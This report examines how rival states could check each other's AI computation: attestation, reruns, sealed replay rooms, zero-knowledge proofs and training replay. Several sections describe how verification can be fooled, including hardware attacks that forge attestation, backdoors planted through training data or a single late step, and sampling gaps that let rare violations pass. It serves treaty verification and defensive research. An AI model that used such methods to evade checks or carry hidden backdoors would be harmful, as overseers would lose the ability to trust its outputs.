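In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. It also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the same processors. An attacker could run an AI model without protection and still present a report that it was protected.

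Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

A month earlier, a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven (2025) had published Battering RAM, an attack on processors with an older type of memory. The university warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reported that both companies again considered physical attacks out of scope, and that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

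In September 2026, a team including KU Leuven and Google researchers went further with an attack called DDRop, described in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On an up-to-date Intel system, they changed the start-up hash that a protected environment uses to prove its identity, so an attacker-controlled environment could pass the check as a trusted one.

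Chip makers sometimes respond to attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, the first from December 2025, for another attack that requires physical access. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced chips designed to resist physical attacks. But these chips belong to the Versal AI Edge series and are not the large GPUs that data centres use for language models.

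Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a product that protects cloud customers, because a cloud company can guard its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with machines. Under a treaty, the state that owns the machines is the suspect, and it can give its best engineers as long as they need to tamper with them. The other state would therefore have to guard or watch the machines to rely on attestation, which removes part of attestation's advantage over inspection.

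Attestation can also fail to guarantee which machine receives a client's data. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. If State A sent secret images to what it believed was the attested machine, an attacker could steal them even though the report was genuine.

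### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China and the United States have already argued about whether a country can trust a chip it didn't make. NVIDIA designed the H20, an AI chip, for sale in China under American export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged hardware backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, but it published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

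NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding such features, saying that criminals and hostile governments would find ways to use them.

The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would bar exports of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location. Its supporters wanted to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location, and repeated that its hardware has no kill switch.

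A location check can use attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check need not give anyone control over the chip, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust the maker's claim that the chip does nothing else.

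NVIDIA's denial could not settle the matter, and it is hard to see what would. Even if the company published the H20's full design, China would still have to establish that the chips it received matched that design. An American official would face the same problem if offered an attestation from a Huawei chip.

### The argument against mutually trusted chips

Cankaya concludes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should largely stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states can both trust. The paper is a 2026 working draft, published partly to invite corrections from experts.

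The main reason to rerun a computation is that nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding circuits or changing its layout. The alteration would have been nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust to inspect nuclear warheads and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

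A trusted GPU would not be enough, because other chips handle the data before and after it. For example, a complex processor has to turn the light in a network cable into bits.

Cankaya therefore treats any chip as untrusted unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. Each side computes on its own hardware, and the two compare results. The only parts both sides must trust are a few that contain no logic, such as an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya applies this principle to private replay, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* does the same, but it suits mutual rerunning even better because there the states share no hardware.

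The argument is strong for chips like the A100, which has about 54 billion transistors, and weaker for a device that only hashes data. The Oxford report relies on that difference when it proposes narrow-purpose hardware. The RAND paper leaves open that states could one day scan a chip and check it against a published design, but it lists this as an unsolved research problem, so a treaty signed in the next few years could not depend on it.

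### Rivals with the same supplier

Rerunning a computation lets a state rely on its own chips instead of a rival's, which helps only if it has its own chips. Few countries can make advanced AI chips, and different brands often come from the same factories. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Apple all have chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. If State A bought from NVIDIA and State B from AMD, their chips would have different designs, but both states might still depend on the same manufacturer.

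An accidental flaw in a chip design that both rivals use can make their wrong results match. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some pairs of numbers incorrectly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, instead of 1.33382. Two rivals who each ran that calculation on a Pentium would have published matching hashes of the wrong answer.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to hide from a rerun than from attestation. If a saboteur changes only State B's result, the outputs differ and the step-by-step search finds the faulty operation. To escape notice, the saboteur has to make both sets of chips produce the same false text.

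Suppose State A's companies supplied State B's chips, and State A wanted a false finding of "breach". Its engineers would have had to build a change into the chips that produced that finding for a model, a prompt and a set of reports that did not yet exist. The states can make this harder by choosing the model after they have bought the hardware. State A is more likely to tamper with drivers and libraries, because a supplier can alter them later. State B should therefore install no updates after the states have agreed on the run specification, and should inspect as much of the software as it can.

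A state without its own chip industry has two other options. It could buy chips from two suppliers in rival countries and run the model on both suppliers' chips, using one of the methods that produce identical bits on different chips. A false match would then require both suppliers to cheat in the same way. It could also use simple processors that it can make or inspect itself, though the run would be slow. A model with eight billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. A processor that did a billion of these each second would take 16 seconds per token, or almost two days for 10,000 tokens. Several thousand sensor reports would take far longer, but if the run specification had the model read them separately, the state could divide them among many processors.

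### Choosing between them, or using both

| | Attestation | Mutual rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One run, plus chips with the right features and protection against tampering | Two runs, plus any slowdown from making the arithmetic match |
| Secrecy | The weights and data can stay hidden if the hardware holds | Both states need the weights, the input and the prompt |
| Who can cheat | The maker, the factory, or an owner who extracts a key or alters the start-up hashes | Someone who controls both states' chips or software, or the two states acting together |
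| What a failure looks like | A false report that passes every check | A mismatch, unless both runs fail in the same way |

The last row matters most between rivals. A report signed with a stolen key looks like a genuine one, so State B could rely on forged reports for years. Attestation also doesn't catch arithmetic errors, because a defective chip still signs its wrong answers. A rerun would normally expose both problems, but it would also raise more false alarms, since any gap in the run specification can cause a mismatch.

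The cost of rerunning depends on how often the states do it. For private replay, Cankaya wants the added verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That budget is too small to repeat every computation, but it may still allow exact checks, because Cankaya's emulator can reproduce a run without slowing the original, and a verifier can apply it to a random sample.

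For the missile question, attestation would add little. Both states already have the model and the reports, and State B learns more from its own run than from a chip's signature on State A's run. If some of the reports had to stay secret, the states would have to leave them out, trust a chip to process them, or arrange a private replay.

Attestation and reruns work well together when there are too many runs to repeat. Suppose a treaty allowed State A to run only approved models, and its chips signed a certificate for each of a million answers. State B could pick 1% of these at random and rerun them on hardware it trusted. If State A had falsified 500 certificates, the sample would have about a 0.7% chance of missing all of them. If State A had falsified only one, the chance would be 99%, so State B would still need to rerun any single decision that mattered.

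The certificates could make these reruns easier by recording the software versions and batch sizes that a verifier needs to reproduce the exact bits. A rerun that contradicted a valid certificate would be a reason to suspect the chips. If the states ruled out both a fault and incomplete records, the most likely explanation would be that someone had obtained a key or altered the software, and State B would have to doubt every other certificate from the same type of chip.

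## How can a computation be checked by rerunning it when its model and data are secret?

Suppose State A and State B also agree that their data centres will run only AI models on an approved list. State B cannot check this by running the same models at home, because State A will not share its companies' model weights or its users' conversations. The states could instead use private replay, in which computers in a secure place rerun a random sample of State A's work. A few thousand checks are enough to expose widespread cheating, but they will almost certainly miss a single forbidden request. Cryptographic proofs, which have become much faster since 2024, may eventually replace the reruns, but they cannot yet cover a large model running on ordinary software.

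### A data centre that both sides trust

Besides reporting whether a rerun matches State A's record, the jointly trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose could run other checks on the work, such as what architecture a model has or whether its published test results are correct, and release only the results. State A could then add up the chip-hours that these checks explain and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

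The facility would need State A's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest protecting both with more secure chips, limits on how much information can leave the building, and staff who live on site and have little outside contact. In 2024 they rated the feasibility of both the reruns and the facility as medium, and roughly estimated that the reruns would take one to five years to develop and the facility one to six.

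### A sealed room with each side's own computers

Cankaya's system overview avoids relying on chips that both sides would have to trust. It puts a sealed room inside State A's own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that State A trusts, one that State B trusts and one that a third party trusts. A check works as follows:

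1. A device on the cable that connects a group of servers to the outside hashes the traffic in both directions, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits, so both states receive them. State A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the device sends State B nothing else.
3. State A stores the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
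4. Later, State B picks some of the hashes at random. State A must supply the matching traffic to the room, plus the weights and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the batch sizes.
5. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the model and compares the outputs. It also checks that the model is on the approved list.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree, and both states see it.

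The clusters can use different chips, because software can imitate the rounding of the chip that did the original work.

A computer fast enough to rerun a large model is too complex to secure fully, so Cankaya divides each cluster in two. A simple computer keeps State A's claimed output and passes only the inputs to a set of fast chips, so a compromised chip cannot pass the check by copying that output.

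If everything matches, the verdict may contain only the hashes that State B asked about. But State B's cluster could deliberately return a wrong verdict, and State B would learn one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, from the resulting mismatch. The states would therefore need to agree on how many mismatches to accept before they investigate.

Arms control researchers have built simpler rooms of this kind. Measuring the radiation from a nuclear warhead can help an inspector confirm that it is real, but the measurements could also reveal its design. Cankaya cites a system called CIVET that analyses the measurements on simple hardware and tells inspectors only whether the warhead passed or failed. The room for AI would have to do far more computing, although Cankaya thinks it could be as small as three server racks.

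### What the design would establish

If a check succeeds, State B learns that a particular piece of traffic came from an approved model, given the input that State A recorded. A check can fail in three ways. If State A cannot produce data that matches the hash, the check fails outright. If the rerun gives a different output, State A may have recorded the wrong details, the equipment may be faulty, or the servers may have done something other than what State A claimed. If the clusters' results differ, no verdict is released from the room, and the states have to find out why.

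Comparing a model with an approved list is simple, but many other rules require judgement. A treaty might ban using AI for fraud, and somebody would have to decide whether a conversation about bank transfers broke the ban. Cankaya proposes that AI inspectors read the sampled conversations inside the room, but it is not yet known how reliable they would be. State A keeps its records, so State B can recheck old ones with better software later.

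The design is a working draft, and Cankaya lists many unsolved problems. Nobody has established how much of the traffic at a data centre's boundary consists of prompts and replies, which affects the resources needed to hash it all. The two states would have to agree on how many bytes each hash covers, how to install and power State B's equipment securely, and how to decide whether a mismatch was a fault or a violation. Training is harder to cover than inference, because the chips in a training run exchange so much data that the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster.

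### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of State A's records are false and State B picks k records at random. Each pick is genuine with probability 1 - p. If there are far more records than picks, the picks are practically independent, so the chance that all k are genuine is (1 - p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 - (1 - p)^k.

If one record in 1,000 is false and State B checks 3,200 records, it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200).

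The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks are as effective for billions of records as for a million. The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record and that State A cannot predict which records State B will pick. State A therefore has to commit to the hashes before State B picks.

This means reruns use little of a large operator's computing power. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer about 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per GPU. At that rate, one GPU could do 3,200 reruns in about an hour. Emulating the chip in software would take at least ten times as much computation. Each of the three clusters has to do the work.

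State B will usually find nothing wrong, and it then needs to know how much cheating it could have missed. Suppose n checks are all clean. The largest share of false records that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

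| Checks, all clean | False share that they rule out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

### Rare but grave violations

Even if 10,000 checks find nothing wrong, up to 0.03% of the records could still be false. At 17 billion requests a day, that would be about five million false records daily.

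A single violation is almost impossible to find this way. If one of the 17 billion requests were for help with a biological weapon, 10,000 random checks would have about a one in 1.7 million chance of including it. To have an even chance, State B would need to rerun half of all the requests.

Cankaya relies partly on deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time, so each violation adds to its risk. This argument is convincing for violations that are useful only on a large scale, such as serving an unapproved model to millions of people, but much weaker when a single request can do the damage. State B can improve its chances of catching a violation by using State A's list to choose what to check, for instance every file labelled as model weights, but a dangerous conversation may look like any other on the list.

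### Proof without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary. State A would do all the computing on its own machines and send State B the proof, which State B could check without the weights. In Cankaya's design, this is the fallback if such proofs become practical.

The proof would show that State A has weights that match a published commitment and a prompt that matches a recorded hash, and that the agreed program turns them into the recorded reply. State B would learn nothing else about the weights or the prompt, though most current proof systems reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Like a rerun, the proof could not show that the reply was correct.

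*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that these systems share. Commitments fix the weights and the intermediate numbers. Lookups verify functions such as exponentials by showing that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. Sumcheck lets State B check a very long sum without adding it up, which is useful because every number in a matrix product is a sum.

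In a small example of sumcheck, State A claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy sums to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. State A adds up the two cases for y and sends the formula that remains, 2 + 7x. State B puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. State B picks a random value for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. State A sends f(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. State B puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
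3. State B picks a random value for y, say 4, for which the new formula gives 71. It computes f(5, 4) itself and also gets 71.

If State A had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value when State B picks x from billions of possibilities. State A would then have to defend that wrong value in the next step, and State B would discover the error at the end. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 steps. In a real proof, State B gets the final value from the commitments, and a zero-knowledge system masks the formulas so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

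### How fast the proofs have become

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The following year, the system in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a short run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about six cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve and mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

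| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | About 1.5 | Ordinary processor | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 111 | One H100 | Yes |

Proving a run still takes far more work than the run itself. Solberg puts the factor at 41 to 50 for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026) puts it at 70 to 95 for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

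Sable would not suit State A, because its proofs reveal some of the numbers inside the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a text of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, neither mode checks that the program drew random tokens correctly.

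*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method, in which the prover commits to every intermediate number and then reveals only those along a few random paths through the model. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a proof with zkLLM. But each check can miss a false result, and it also reveals the weights along the path, so the method suits open models better than State A's secret ones.

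### How many processors the proofs would need

Cankaya used zkLLM's speed to estimate the computing power needed to monitor the 200,000 GPUs in the earlier example. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU produces about 108 proofs a day. One hundred GPUs, or 0.05% of the total, produce about 11,000 a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. If none of these proofs reveals cheating, the 3/n rule puts the share of that day's requests affected by cheating below 0.028%.

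That estimate is for a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, so the same assurance would require 1,000 GPUs. This assumes that proving time keeps growing with the square root of model size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, which stopped at 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose tests stopped at the same size, found a similar pattern in a related type of proof. A 104-fold increase in model size multiplied proving time by 8.3, but the time needed to commit to the weights grew roughly in proportion to model size.

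FlashProve's speed suggests that the estimate for the smaller model is too high. At 111 tokens per second, one H100 can produce proofs for about 9,400 texts of 1,024 tokens a day, so two could produce more proofs than Cankaya's 100 GPUs, although each proof would cover a text half as long. The tenfold increase is still untested, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only slightly more weights per token than zkLLM's largest model.

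### The trouble with rounded numbers

These proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, the way hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Wrapping can make a false statement look true. If numbers wrap around at 7, 3 × 4 gives 5, so a prover could pass off 5 as the real product. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg had to show that no calculation Sable checks can get large enough for wrapping to hide an error.

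Floating-point rounding is harder to deal with. Sable and FlashProve avoid it by converting the model to whole numbers, as Karim's tritify does for reruns. Solberg found that the converted Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the BF16 original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the figure was about 91% on one set of texts and 93% on another. The loss of ability can be small. Two other models Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

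The converted model may be good enough for customers, but a proof about it does not verify the original model's replies. If State A served customers with the original, the two models' outputs would soon diverge, and the proof would not match the traffic that State B's device had hashed. State A would have to serve the converted model from the start or prove every rounding step of the original.

Cankaya's emulator can reproduce those steps for a rerun, but running it inside a zero-knowledge proof remains an open problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) tries to prove replies from ordinary floating-point software directly and has so far produced full proofs for a model with 0.6 billion weights. For large models that run on ordinary software, State B would still need the sealed room.

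## Can rerunning the training show how a model was made?

State A and State B can check where a model's weights came from by repeating its training, but only if its makers planned for this from the start. In 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model, and published a hash for every training step, so anyone can replay a step and compare the result. A complete replay would prove that the declared data and recipe produced the weights, but not that the data were harmless. The training run took nearly seven times as long as it would have with standard software, and one large open model from 2026 has 340 times as many weights as Open-1B.

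### Why the origin of the weights matters

In the missile example, both states hash the weights to confirm that they hold the same file, but they might not know how it was made. Suppose a company in State A trained the model. It could have added documents to the training data that taught the model to treat ambiguous reports about State B as evidence of missiles. Every rerun would still match, because both states would be running the same tampered model.

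State B could test the model before accepting it, but it can only test inputs that it thinks of. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that auditors can target their tests better if they know what a model learned from, such as texts on writing cyberattacks. They mention that countries with military AI systems may not believe each other's claims. A developer can lie about its training data, so the auditor needs a way to check that the declared data produced the weights.

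### Why training is harder to replay than inference

In each training step, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a batch of text. The results make up the gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights before moving on to the next batch.

In a large run, many chips share each batch, and the program adds up their gradients. The order of addition normally depends on the number of chips and how the network connects them. The gradient can also vary on a single chip, because calculating it often involves atomic additions. When *DASH* (2026) repeated one such calculation with ordinary kernels, the results differed by around 0.0001 from run to run.

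The data order usually depends on the cluster too. Standard software gives each chip its own share of the texts and its own random number generator, so a run on 16 chips groups the texts into different batches than a run on eight does.

Any difference then stays in the weights and carries over into all the later steps, whereas during inference a tiny change in the scores usually disappears when the program picks a token. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that training runs on three types of NVIDIA chip drifted steadily apart, even with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. Models trained on different chips can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different answers to individual questions.

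### Earlier attempts

The first methods did not require a replay to match the original training exactly. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that they had trained it, for example after someone had stolen a copy. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used between saves. A verifier reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most, and accepts the record if each result is within a set distance of the saved weights. Honest training changes the weights in small steps, so a forged record that jumps to a stolen model's weights should contain a conspicuously large change.

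The verifier also has to check the starting weights, or a thief could claim that a stolen model was its random starting point. The trainer must either show that the starting weights pass a statistical test of randomness or supply a similar record for the model it started from.

Jia and colleagues argued that a forgery would take at least as much work as real training. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers constructed false records that passed the check with less work. A forger could choose "random" starting weights close to the target weights, or invent training data that pushed the model towards them.

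Choi and colleagues block both tricks by calculating the random seed from hashes of all the training data, plus a number the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document completely changes the weights and the order, so the trainer cannot tailor a document to a known point in the run.

Choi and colleagues also found a test based on the fact that a model briefly does better on texts it has just trained on. Each saved copy should therefore do unusually well on the data listed just before it. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training. However, the verifier can't use this test to find texts that the trainer left off the list. Rerunning part of the training can reveal these unlisted additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small ones, including those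 that plant a backdoor.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance. Both parties calculate in FP64, a more precise format than FP32, and round to FP32 after each layer. Two chips then nearly always round to the same number. They can differ when a value is almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers, so the trainer records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor copies its choices.

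This worked for an image model and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Runs on the three types of chip ended with identical weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. A trainer could falsify some of its rounding choices to get a slightly different model, but Srivastava and colleagues think it could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choice. They left training on several machines at once to future work.

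### How Open-1B fixed the order of everything

Donaghy and colleagues avoided the need for a rounding log by making every machine carry out the same operations in the same order. Gensyn's RepOps library does this for the arithmetic on each chip. To train on a cluster, they also had to fix the order of the data and the order in which the chips' gradients are added.

The program treats the training data as one long sequence. The seed determines which source supplies the next document and the order in which each source's documents appear. The program joins the documents, cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, and assigns the windows to the GPUs in rotation. With 48 GPUs, numbered from 0, window 60 goes to GPU 12, and with eight it goes to GPU 4. In both cases, the model trains on it at the same step.

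The gradients were added in three stages. For most of the run, each GPU first added up the gradients from six small batches. The eight GPUs in each server then added their totals in numerical order. Finally, the six servers combined their totals in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. They then added the totals of the first two pairs together, and added the third pair's total to the result.

Even an average could differ between machines. To divide by six, an ordinary processor does the division directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by one sixth. The two results can differ in the last bit, so Donaghy and colleagues made every machine multiply.

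After each step, the cluster hashed the data used, the gradients, the new weights and the optimiser's records. An auditor with one ordinary computer can replay the step by doing the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adding the gradients together in the original order. The auditor then updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

The original run included a partial test of this. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first time the steps were run. This tested repeatability on one cluster and did not test whether different kinds of chip produce the same results.

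### What the run cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. It trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips, including 27.8 days of actual training.

Without hashing, RepOps made training 5 to 7 times slower than optimised PyTorch. Hashing added about six seconds to each step on the full cluster, or a fifth of the total time. PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as RepOps with hashing and could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all the hashing time by moving that work from the servers' main processors to the GPUs.

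The resulting model is also weaker than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size:

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.2 | 26.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 3.3 |

OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues say the slowdown and limited resources kept them from using more. The 8-bit arithmetic, which they chose because it made RepOps faster, also hurt training somewhat, since PyTorch in BF16 reached a lower training error with the same recipe and data.

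### How many steps auditors must replay

To verify the whole run, auditors have to replay every step, because one false step can change the final weights. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the run. A laptop would take far longer. The researchers therefore propose splitting the work among many volunteers. A thousand volunteers with an H100 each could finish in under a day.

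The volunteers would need a list of who checks what. If they each picked steps at random, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked after 80,957 replays. Blocks of 100 steps would be simplest to assign, because Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps. To check step 4,250 from those files, a volunteer has to start at step 4,200 and replay 50 steps. Storing a checkpoint for every step would take 1.3 petabytes, since each is about 16 gigabytes.

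Checking only a random sample is much cheaper, but it works only if the trainer cheated often. If auditors replay a share s of the steps and the trainer altered k of them, the chance of missing all the altered steps is about (1 - s)^k. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would have to replay:

| Altered steps | Share to replay | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76,900 |
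| 10 | 26% | 21,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240 |

Altering a single step can greatly change the final model. State A could train honestly up to step 40,000, swap in the weights of a different model, and continue honestly from there. Choi and colleagues call this "gluing." They note that the sudden jump in the weights reveals the swap, so auditors should always replay the steps with the largest changes.

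Adding a few documents would be harder to spot. Most steps of the Open-1B run used 1,152 windows of text each, and Donaghy and colleagues cite research finding that a backdoor can be planted with only a few data points. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted in a single step, but State A could plant it in one of the last steps.

State B would have little reason to trust the reports of volunteers it did not know. The model is small enough that State B could replay the whole run itself in about a month on 48 H100s. Better still, both states could train the model at the same time, each on its own chips, and exchange hashes after every step. They would notice a mismatch at once, and a search like the one in *Verde* could then find the operation that caused it. This would double the computing needed, but neither state would have to rely on a sample or on anyone else's replay.

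### What a complete match proves

If every step matches, the declared data, seed and recipe produced these weights, so State A cannot have added a secret document or adjusted the weights by hand. Donaghy and colleagues therefore claim only that an audit can detect backdoors planted with *undisclosed* data, and they note that it does not remove a model's biases.

A backdoor in the disclosed data would pass the audit. Open-1B's data mix contains 332 million documents from four public collections, about 80% of it text from the web. Donaghy and colleagues relied mainly on the filters that the collections' makers had already applied. If someone had put poisoned pages on the web and the filters had missed them, every honest replay would include them and every hash would match. Reading all the documents at one a minute, without a break, would take more than 600 years, but State B could at least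 search them by computer for every mention of its missiles.

The choice of seed also gives the trainer some influence over the model. Open-1B used 42, a common choice among programmers, but a trainer could train with several seeds and keep the model it preferred. Choi and colleagues also cite an attack that steers a model just by reordering the training data. The two states should commit to the data first and then generate the seed together, so neither can arrange the data to suit the seed.

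### Trusting Gensyn's library

Gensyn has published Open-1B's data, training code and replay software, but Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "a proprietary library". An auditor who cannot read its source code has to trust that it does the arithmetic they describe. A hidden instruction could, for example, alter the weights at one step, and the hashes would still match because the replay would repeat the alteration. Using a different chip would not help, because the auditor would still be running the same library.

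Gensyn could solve this by letting auditors read and compile the code, or State B could write its own library from a complete description of the rules. If State B's replay then gave the same hashes, it would no longer have to trust RepOps. The published description covers the main rules, but State B would also need the exact order of operations in every kernel, since a single difference in rounding would change the hashes.

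### How far this is from the largest models

The open model Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights and uses about 55 billion of them for each token. The default set-up in *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to training the model, has 768 GPUs, 16 times as many as Open-1B used.

Replaying one step on an ordinary device would no longer be practical. In the formats that Open-1B used, the weights and the optimiser's records would take up 5.5 terabytes. Each token would also need roughly 34 times as much computation, so a step with the same number of tokens would take an H100 more than eight hours, even if it had enough memory. More sums would also have to be done in a fixed order, because NVIDIA's default set-up splits individual matrix multiplications between two chips and Open-1B's set-up did not.

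Exact repetition takes much less computation if everyone uses the same type of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic training of a very large model with minimal slowdown, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bit-for-bit comparison in *OpGuard* to find bugs in industrial training runs. If State A and State B accepted one maker's chips, they could probably replay much larger runs than Open-1B's, although a full replay would still take as much computation as the original training.

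Other researchers are trying to make partial checks more reliable. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) take a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay some updates at random. The fingerprint is designed so that a cheat must alter many weights at once to leave it unchanged. Training a model with two billion weights took at most 19% longer with this method. But the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a scrambled program running on its own machine, which is risky if the trainer is a rival state. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients from different hardware and tolerates small differences, which a careful cheat could again exploit.

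Open-1B's published run also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own answers. To replay reinforcement learning, auditors would have to reproduce both the answers and the weight updates exactly. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their method because the model generates the data during training, so the trainer cannot commit to the data in advance.

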